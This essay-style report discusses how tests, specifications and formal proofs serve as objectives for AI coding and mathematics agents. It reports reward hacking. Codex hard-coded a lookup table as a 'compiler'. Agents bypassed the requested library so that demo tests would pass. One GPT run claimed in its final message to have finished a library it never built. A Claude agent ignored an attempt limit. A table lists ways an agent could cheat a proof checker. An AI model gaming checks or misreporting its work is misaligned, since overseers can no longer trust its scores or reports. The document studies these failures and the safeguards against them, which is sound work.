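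Cheating is easier to detect in shorter or clearer cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems. Researchers can also plant a shortcut and record whether an agent uses it, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does. This detects every use of the planted shortcut but misses all other cheating, so it gives only a minimum estimate of how often the agent cheats.

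For a researcher with limited time, these tools are probably most useful for narrowing the search. People cannot read 1,601 long logs, but they can carefully read the ten winning methods. This would not catch every attempt, but it would focus their reading on the ones that could change the conclusion.

### The cost of safeguards

Good safeguards take a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues reproduced every published result before using a benchmark, and two reviewers checked each task. Three benchmarks needed training code that the original release did not include. Only ten of 497 benchmarks from one conference track met the selection rules, so the questions that are easiest to protect against trivial solutions may not be the most important ones to study.

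Gates can also reject methods that some people would want. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, the best accepted method scored 21.6%, while the best rejected one scored 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten kinds of misbehavior. The gate rejected it because unnecessary refusals rose from 1.01 to 1.87 on a scale of 1 to 10. A developer might accept that increase for a much safer model, but the gate disqualified any method with a measurable increase. Researchers should choose such limits deliberately and report which methods the limits excluded.

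The easiest checks, such as scoring an empty solution and hiding the test answers, are worth doing for almost any automated search. More demanding audits make more sense when a wrong answer would affect a product or later research. Even then, patches can fail, as they did in the weak-to-strong study, so the plan should allow for more than one revision.

These safeguards help only if there is a measure to protect. Chen and colleagues note that some alignment failures are too new or rare to have benchmarks, which leaves agents with nothing to optimize. Others may appear only after days of work, making each test slow and expensive. The researchers suggest building systems that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation. Someone would still have to check that the evaluation captured the failure, and that a model could not pass it by refusing everything.

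## Tests and written specifications as objectives for coding agents

Software developers usually have a measure of success already, because they write automatic tests. A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A coding agent can run a suite of tests repeatedly, use the share of tests its code passes as a score, and stop when the code passes them all.

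A specification is a written description of what the software must do, and it applies to every possible input. Tests check only a few of those inputs, so passing the tests doesn't show that the code meets the specification. Showing that would take a machine-checked proof.

### A sorting function that passes its tests

Suppose the specification reads: "Given a list of numbers, return the same numbers from smallest to largest." The developer adds four tests:

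| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [10, −4, 0] | [−4, 0, 10] |
| [5] | [5] |
| [] | [] |

An agent submits this Python function:

```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))
```

The function passes all four tests, but it is wrong. The `set` command discards repeated values, so the function turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. This violates the specification, which requires the function to return the same numbers it was given, but none of the tests contains a repeated value. An agent could also pass the tests by storing the four expected outputs in a table and looking them up.

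The developer can add a test with a repeated number, but only if they think of that case. There are 10²⁰ possible lists of ten whole numbers from 1 to 100, so nobody can test them all.

### SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far test scores can mislead on large programs. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The researchers then run hidden tests that combine the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, and a hidden one might do both in one query. The researchers define:

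gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The reference solutions pass both sets, so a correct program has a gap of zero.

Every model could reach a near-perfect visible score, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gaps rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had gaps.

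The most extreme case came from OpenAI's Codex, which had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the saved result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

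Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as a measure of reward hacking, which seems too broad. The hidden tests are harder, so an honest but imperfect programmer would also score lower on them. Even a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap is more useful as a measure of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

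Adding combined tests to the visible set had mixed results. It cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap widened by 25 points. More tests seem to help when an agent could have done the work but had no reason to, and to help much less when the work is too hard for it.

A large test suite can also miss a whole category of input. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier built a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, all of which the compiler passed. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The standard suite checks only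 valid programs. About half of the hidden tests came from that suite, and without them the compiler's hidden score would be about 66%.

### Building to the test

An agent can also pass fair tests without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of code that other developers can reuse. The agents had a working version written for a different web framework, so they could check exactly how the table should behave. The researchers scored the result with 222 tests that operated the table in a browser.

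A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use it. Because the demo might not have done so, the researchers also read the code to check whether it called the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the grid.

Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made three attempts at three levels of access to the tests. With access, an agent could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code.

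| Access to the tests | Claude's scores (of 222) | GPT's scores (of 222) | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, with looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With access, they scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the 12 runs they put at least one of the four functions directly into the demo, and the library's version was missing or unused. In one GPT run, the agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and built no library, yet the agent reported in its final message that it had finished a table with sorting, selection and resizing. In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran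 them, and it produced a real library.

The researchers checked their reading of the code by disabling functions in the libraries. When they disabled resizing in one GPT library, the demo still passed all 29 resizing tests. Disabling it in a Claude library that the demo actually used made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. The distinction is slight, though, because the agents still raised the score in a way that didn't serve its purpose. The score depended only on the demo, while the user wanted the library. The researcher could address this by writing the demo and having the agent supply only the library. Ma and colleagues did nearly this when they scored the runs without access, none of which had produced a demo.

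The study tested only two agents on one task, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Claude bypassed the library only under the looser instructions, so the warning may have helped, but three runs per condition are too few to be sure.

Agents sometimes disregard failures they have seen. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests that coding agents failed to fulfill. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in grading had appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was still failing the last time it appeared there.

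### What maintainers would accept

Open-source projects have a stricter check than tests, because a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes were attempts to fix issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and most had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

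Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get a corrected rate of 50%.

After this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test pass rates. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

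The correction is reasonable but imprecise. With 47 changes, the 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected rate in the example could be between 42% and 62%. The correction also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good changes equally often whether a person or a model wrote them.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments. The study therefore doesn't show that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The comparison favored the models in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests when they would normally require tests.

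### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject a program that does everything the user asked. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave this as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

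In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a diagram tool to recognize Python type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

In 18.8% of cases, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had requested. For example, one original code change fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The benchmark's description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.

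The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. It does imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. METR found only one wrongly rejected solution among 27 issues, but its sample was small and didn't focus on hard problems.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and all the leading models it tested had seen some of them in training. Contamination makes narrow tests worse, because a model that remembers the original solution can supply a detail the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled this from a particular release of the software.

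OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests so thin that incomplete solutions could pass, and task descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. A benchmark with these flaws can underrate a model on some tasks and overrate it on others, and the errors may not cancel out.

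Both benchmarks use tests that developers on real projects wrote to check one particular solution. A developer who writes an objective for an agent can avoid much of this problem by stating every name and format that the tests rely on. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, divides each written requirement into four parts: the goal, the interface contract (how to launch the program and what files it must deliver), the constraints, and the resources. An interface contract could have included the name `get_annotation`.

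### What specifications, properties and references add

A written specification gives the agent requirements that the visible tests omit. It helps only if the agent reads and follows it, which hidden tests can check.

Property-based tests come closer to covering the specification. The developer states a rule that every output must satisfy, and a program checks the rule on many randomly generated inputs. Two rules are enough for sorting:

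1. No number in the output is larger than the next one.
2. Every value appears as many times in the output as in the input.

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first rule. The second rule catches that function, and it also catches the one that drops repeats if the inputs include repeats. If each list contains ten random numbers from 1 to 100, about 37% of the lists will contain a repeat, and the chance that 20 lists all miss the error is about 1 in 11,000. If the numbers range up to a billion, the chance that 20 lists catch it is only about 1 in a million. The developer no longer has to think of each case, but still has to choose a sensible way to generate them.

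Few programs have rules as complete as these. For a compiler or a data table, it is often easier to compare the output of the agent's program with that of a reference implementation, an existing program whose behavior is treated as correct, on the same inputs. The reference settles cases that a written description might leave unclear. However, somebody must already have built it, and the agent has to copy its bugs. In the Microsoft study, any bug in the original table was officially part of the specification.

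*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well agents can work mainly from written specifications, using 22 kinds of software with detailed public standards, such as parsers for web pages and programming languages. An agent received the standard, a task statement, fixed names for the main functions, and 10% of the tests. It wrote the program in MoonBit, a new programming language with little existing code to copy. The agent could submit any number of times and learned each time whether it had passed the hidden tests.

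The tests included cases from the standards, inputs from property-based generators, and randomly damaged inputs. People checked that the expected results agreed with the standards. The study didn't compare these kinds of tests, so it can't show how much the property-based ones contributed.

Agents did well on the smaller systems. The four leading models solved all six easy tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex also solved all eight medium ones. The hard tasks separated the models, but which one came out ahead depends on how one counts:

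| Model | Hard tasks solved (of 8) | Average share of tests passed per task | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 81.1% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Each of the first three models leads on one measure. Opus 4.6 passed the most tests overall because more than half of them belonged to a single task, a web page parser that only it completed. The official criterion is passing every test, so GPT-5.2-Codex failed a logic-solving task despite passing 4,305 of its 4,312 tests. This criterion makes sense for software that must follow a standard, but it doesn't distinguish a program with a few rare faults from one that hardly works.

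### Rebuilding games from finished programs

In some projects, such as decompiling video games, passing the automatic check is almost the same as reaching the goal. A finished game consists of machine code that people can barely read. Decompiling it means reconstructing source code from that machine code, which volunteers did by hand for years, one function at a time.

The strictest form is matching decompilation. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game, using the original compiler and settings. If the bytes are identical, the program will behave identically on every input, not just a tested sample. The check also gives the agent a quick and definite answer, so it can work for hours without a person judging its attempts.

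In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes instructions for rebuilding *Snowboard Kids 2* that resemble a small written objective. The agent tries to match one function. If it succeeds, it adds the code to the project, checks that the whole game still builds, and saves the result. If it makes no progress after more than ten attempts, it records the function as difficult and stops. Claude sometimes ignored this limit. Even so, the share of matched code reached 45% by December 2, after rising only from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November, according to a chart that Willison describes. The faster progress came with both a new model and a new way of running it, so the check doesn't account for all of the improvement.

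Volunteers also did much of the preparation. TechSpot notes that many of the games in recent headlines build on five or six years of human work. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that, by October 2026, agents had made the work so easy that one reverse-engineering community shut down.

Source code can compile to the same bytes as the original program and still be unreadable. Willison writes that a good match should look like something a developer of that era could plausibly have written, with simple logic and sensible data structures. Without that requirement, an agent might paste the original machine instructions into the source file, which would match perfectly but wouldn't help anyone understand the program. The byte comparison can also be too strict, since it rejects code that behaves the same but compiles to different bytes.

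The task also has to be well posed. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* gives the example of machine code divided in the wrong place, with one "function" running on into the next. No self-contained function can match such a fragment, so the agent either fails or cheats.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows what can happen without an exact check. Heumann and others spent three months using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They covered about 80% of the game, and the rebuilt version started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but often wrong. Agents had invented some logic, removed other logic, and replaced simple memory access with a far slower method.

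Heumann blames the lack of objective acceptance criteria. Because the team also wanted to modernize the game, the reviewer could not tell mistakes from intended improvements, and it accepted the justifications that other agents wrote in their comments. The team later set modernization aside to focus on the original behavior, and decided it needed an automatic check that each function matched the original.

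### From software to research code

Much of this applies to research code. A researcher can specify the names and formats that an evaluation depends on, keep some tests hidden from the agent, and make those tests run the whole experiment instead of its separate parts. When an agent reproduces a published experiment, the researcher can compare its result with the published one. Property-based tests are useful too. For example, a test can check that shuffling the evaluation questions doesn't change a model's accuracy.

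Testing the parts alone can be misleading. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out single operations on an AI chip. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a full model. Some of these improvements may have been real but too small to notice in a full training run, because each kernel accounts for only part of the training time (Amdahl's law). But with longer searches, the gap between the share of kernels that improved alone and the share that improved training grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

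Asking agents to review their own work did not reliably reduce misleading results. When the researchers prompted a review after each score improvement, the share of misleading kernel results fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, such as scheduling and packing problems, the same method raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Research code differs most from ordinary software when the experiment is new, because nobody knows what the output should be. An incorrect analysis usually returns a believable number, whereas a list from an incorrect sorting function is visibly out of order or incomplete. Researchers can partly solve this by testing the code on artificial data with a known answer. In the flattery study, they could give the program 39 replies that endorse the user's action, 61 that decline to, and 50 that avoid the question. The correct endorsement rate is 39%, because the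 formula leaves out evasive replies. A program that included them in the total would return 26%.

Researchers can also use artificial data to estimate an experiment's power by adding an effect of realistic size and counting how often the analysis finds it.

None of these tests can check whether the researcher chose the right thing to measure. Even with bug-free code for counting cheerful words, the Personas agent's measure of cheerfulness would have been partly circular.

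## Formal statements in mathematics: an exact check of a possibly wrong question

Nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true, but any proof of it can be checked exactly. A mathematician writes the conjecture and the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Unlike software tests, an accepted proof covers every case in the statement. Most recent AI work of this kind uses Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks proofs. Lean's library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and known theorems.

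### What Lean guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the statement as written. Lean can't check that the statement says what the mathematician meant. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A careless translation might read:

```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
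```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include zero. This version is therefore false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and an agent could disprove it in a few lines. Adding the conditions 0 < a and 0 < b fixes it.

Other mistakes make a hard statement trivially true. If the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, no case satisfies them, so the theorem holds whatever it concludes. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 and 3 ÷ 0 both equal 0.

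An agent could also try to fool the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI models 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, and used a tool called Comparator to check the results:

| Way to cheat | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Prove a similar but easier theorem | The theorem must match a trusted copy exactly |
| Redefine a term used in the statement | Every definition behind the statement must match too |
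| Assume the result as an axiom | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel's check | The kernel rechecks the whole proof from scratch |
| Alter the software on the agent's machine | Only the text of the proof leaves that machine |

People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox it runs in. That leaves far less room for cheating than the score in the weak-to-strong study did, but an accepted proof answers the intended question only if the trusted copy of the statement is right.

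### Two Erdős problems with easy answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes worded them unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Problem 124 concerns sums of powers. Take several whole numbers (the bases), all at least 3, and list the powers of each: 1, d, d², and so on. Suppose that:

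1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions add up to exactly 1, and the combined list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave this problem to Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, which found a proof and checked it in Lean within hours. The answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If a sorted list starts with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every whole number up to the list's total is a sum of entries. To see that the criterion applies, take any entry *x* greater than 1, and let dᵐ be the largest power of *d* below *x*. The powers of *d* below *x* add up to:

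1 + d + … + dᵐ = (dᵐ⁺¹ − 1) / (d − 1) ≥ (x − 1) / (d − 1)

The last step holds because dᵐ⁺¹ is at least *x*. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires.

The loophole is the 1 at the start of each list. In a harder version, which Erdős and three coauthors published in 1996, the lists start at a higher power and the bases have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and no 1s, the combined list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so the criterion fails at the first entry and numbers such as 5 cannot be formed. The bases must have no common factor because, without the 1s, bases that are all multiples of 3 can form only multiples of 3.

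Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the AI had solved the easier of two versions, and speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem when he repeated it in 1997. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in the company's public library of formal conjectures, now states the two versions separately.

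Problem 728 is about how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. As Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* notes, the website's version was trivial because it put no upper limit on a + b. Choosing a = b = n makes the gap n and both products n! × n!. The formal version therefore requires the gap to lie between two multiples of log n, and a and b each to exceed some fixed fraction of n.

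In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to prove that such numbers exist. Tao wrote that, after some feedback on a first attempt, the AI had solved the problem in its intended spirit, as reconstructed by the website's community. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) then translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. In the first version, the main theorem left out the lower limits on *a* and *b*, which allows another trivial answer, *a* = *n* and *b* = *k*. The proof is sound and establishes more than the theorem states, since its *a* and *b* are both close to *n*/2. Sothanaphan added a condition to the theorem five days later.

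### Google's study of 700 problems

These two cases were not unusual. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that the website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and its own AI verifier picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

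| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers, but only 13 of the remaining 63 (21%) answered the intended question.

Feng and colleagues write that formal verification can't help with misinterpreted problems, which seems slightly too pessimistic. In most cases, Aletheia had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions. "Convolution", for example, has two common meanings. Translating the problems into Lean beforehand would have forced someone to choose a meaning, and a knowledgeable person would probably have chosen the right one.

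Translation would not have helped when the published wording was wrong. Problem 75 asks for an infinite graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) with certain properties. The website had copied it accurately from a paper in which Erdős left out a requirement on the number of points. Aletheia's solution was correct for the problem as listed, and the team discovered the omission only by consulting outside experts.

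An automated search will tend to find badly worded problems even when most problems are well worded. The study's 50 misdirected answers came from 700 problems, so it doesn't show that most Erdős problems are badly worded. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems are worded in a way that makes them easy. If an AI solves all of these and 1% of the other 950, about 84% of its solutions will be to misworded problems. Extreme scores are suspect for much the same reason.

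### Checking that a formal statement is faithful

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's library, sorts unfaithful statements into three groups by the source of the error. In the first, the original is clear but was mistranslated. In the second, the original leaves something unstated. Problem 978, for example, concerns whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are free of certain prime powers. Attempts to formalize it showed that it needed several more conditions, including one to rule out polynomials whose every value is divisible by the same forbidden power. In the third group, the original itself is wrong, as with problem 75.

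Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements in the library, which now holds 7,559 statements. At least 83% of these errors arose in translation. These counts don't give a reliable error rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain. They also don't show how often AI mistranslates, because people wrote the early entries by hand and most recent contributors use AI tools.

The risk also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures about integer sequences that a Gemini-based agent translated into Lean. These mostly involve integers and simple operations, so they are easier to translate correctly than statements that rest on a long chain of definitions. For harder material, people still check each statement. An AI pipeline translated 18 of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and Bloom reviewed every one against the original problem.

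Reviewers for the DeepMind library need to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors also add small theorems to test new definitions. For example, someone who defines "prime" could prove that 2 is prime and 1 is not. More than a third of the library consists of such tests and other supporting facts about definitions.

Google DeepMind also regularly runs AI provers on the whole library to try to prove or disprove its statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find mistranslations, so a surprisingly easy proof of an open conjecture has been a good sign that the formal statement mistranslates it. This sign will become less reliable as AI systems solve more problems that really are hard.

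It helps if the agent that writes the proof does not control the statement. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes Tao on problem 367, where Alexeev let Aristotle formalize the proof but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026), which formalized proofs from two research papers, received the target theorems in a separate file.

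Several of the largest results of 2026 used statements that were already public. Formal proofs against the DeepMind library's existing statements confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, two famous questions in algebra and geometry. OpenAI also used the library's statement, changing only technical details such as notation, when it proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an external force. As with preregistration, nobody could adjust the question to fit the answer. The official Navier–Stokes problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an external force. Its proof doesn't settle what happens without a force, which some mathematicians may care about more.

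How much a reader has to check depends on the statement and has little to do with the length of the proof. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. A reader can check the statement in a minute, because it uses only whole numbers, powers and addition. In October, Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its statement is much harder to check. Every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, and a reader has to check the definitions of all of these. If one definition were too broad, the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians think.

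### When the answer depends on what counts as a step

Even a question without mistakes can have different answers under different assumptions. The Fourier transform converts *n* samples of a signal into the frequencies that make it up. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* arithmetic operations. Researchers have long asked whether fewer would be enough, and the answer depends on what counts as an operation.

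In the linear-circuit model, each operation takes two earlier values, multiplies them by fixed constants and adds the results. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) reports that OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in this model. About n√(log n) are enough, and no circuit can compute the transform with substantially fewer. The result has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

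Even a small change to the model can change the answer. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved that if the constants can't exceed some fixed size, the usual form of the transform needs about n log n operations, so any circuit that beats this must use constants that grow with *n*. The two theorems are compatible because they concern different models, and someone who asked only for the fastest Fourier transform would not have specified which model they meant.

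Neither theorem gives the time a computer will take. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, but both formulas leave out constant factors that could cancel the advantage. They also omit the time needed to move data in and out of memory. An engineer who wants faster software would have to measure running time on a particular machine.

### What remains for people to judge

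When a problem has several reasonable readings, someone has to choose one or report them all. Problem 741 uses the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As one counts higher, this share may settle on a single value or keep rising and falling. In a separate Google project, an AI agent disproved the statement for sets whose share settles and proved it for "upper density", the highest level that the share keeps approaching. The version for the lowest such level is still open. For ambiguous problems, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the reading closest to the problem's spirit, usually the hardest one.

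Lean also can't show whether a result is new. Feng and colleagues found earlier solutions to nine of the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. They had at one point counted nine new solutions, but only four remained after their literature search and checks by outside experts. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still puts the number of new solutions at five. Searching the literature was harder than checking the proofs, and some answers appeared only as passing remarks in old papers.

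A correct proof also doesn't show that the problem was worth solving. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the early AI solutions, including the one to problem 728, are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. Partly in response to this concern, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* to be important enough that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the four other models resolved none.

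One of the two was problem 74, about infinite graphs in which every group of *n* points can be colored with two colors, so that linked points get different colors, after deleting at most f(n) lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly *f* grows. GPT-6 Astra proved that for some slowly growing *f*, three colors are always enough. The formal theorem establishes only that such an *f* exists. When Bloom studied the argument, it appeared to work for *f* of about log n / log log n, which is much more useful to know but which the formal statement didn't require.

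## Fixed objectives and open-ended search in discovery

An objective can state exactly what a researcher wants and still be a poor guide to finding it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have argued this since 2008, first in technical papers and later in a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They say people often reach ambitious goals through intermediate steps, or stepping stones, that don't resemble the goal. For example, early electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes. Someone ranking the inventions of 1910 by their resemblance to a computer would have passed over the vacuum tube.

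A score can identify a finished solution perfectly and still rank early attempts in the wrong order. This problem differs from Goodhart's law, in which a score stops tracking the goal once agents optimize for that score.

### The maze experiment

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm runs a population of 250 such networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with slight changes, and repeats. The networks start simple and gradually gain neurons and connections.

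The goal-directed version scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished, measured in a straight line. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends lie near the goal, and the correct route passes through places farther away. A robot stuck in a dead end therefore outscores one partway along the correct route. Researchers call an objective like this deceptive.

The alternative, novelty search, rewards robots for doing something new:

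1. Run each robot and record its behavior, which here means only the place where it finished.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots.
3. Calculate the robot's novelty, ρ, as its average distance from those neighbors.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. Make altered copies of the most novel robots, and repeat.
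6. Stop when a robot reaches the goal.

In symbols, with μ₁ to μₖ as the neighbors of robot *x*:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

Suppose *k* is 3. A robot that finishes in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbors, has a novelty of 2. One that finishes in an empty corridor, at distances of 20, 30 and 40, has a novelty of 30, even if it is farther from the goal.

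The table shows how many runs solved each maze within 250,000 attempts:

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, while goal-directed search needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, choosing robots by their distance from the goal worked no better than choosing them at random.

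Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it can't show how common deception is. Someone who knew the maze could also have removed most of the deception by measuring distance along the corridors, but in research the route is usually unknown.

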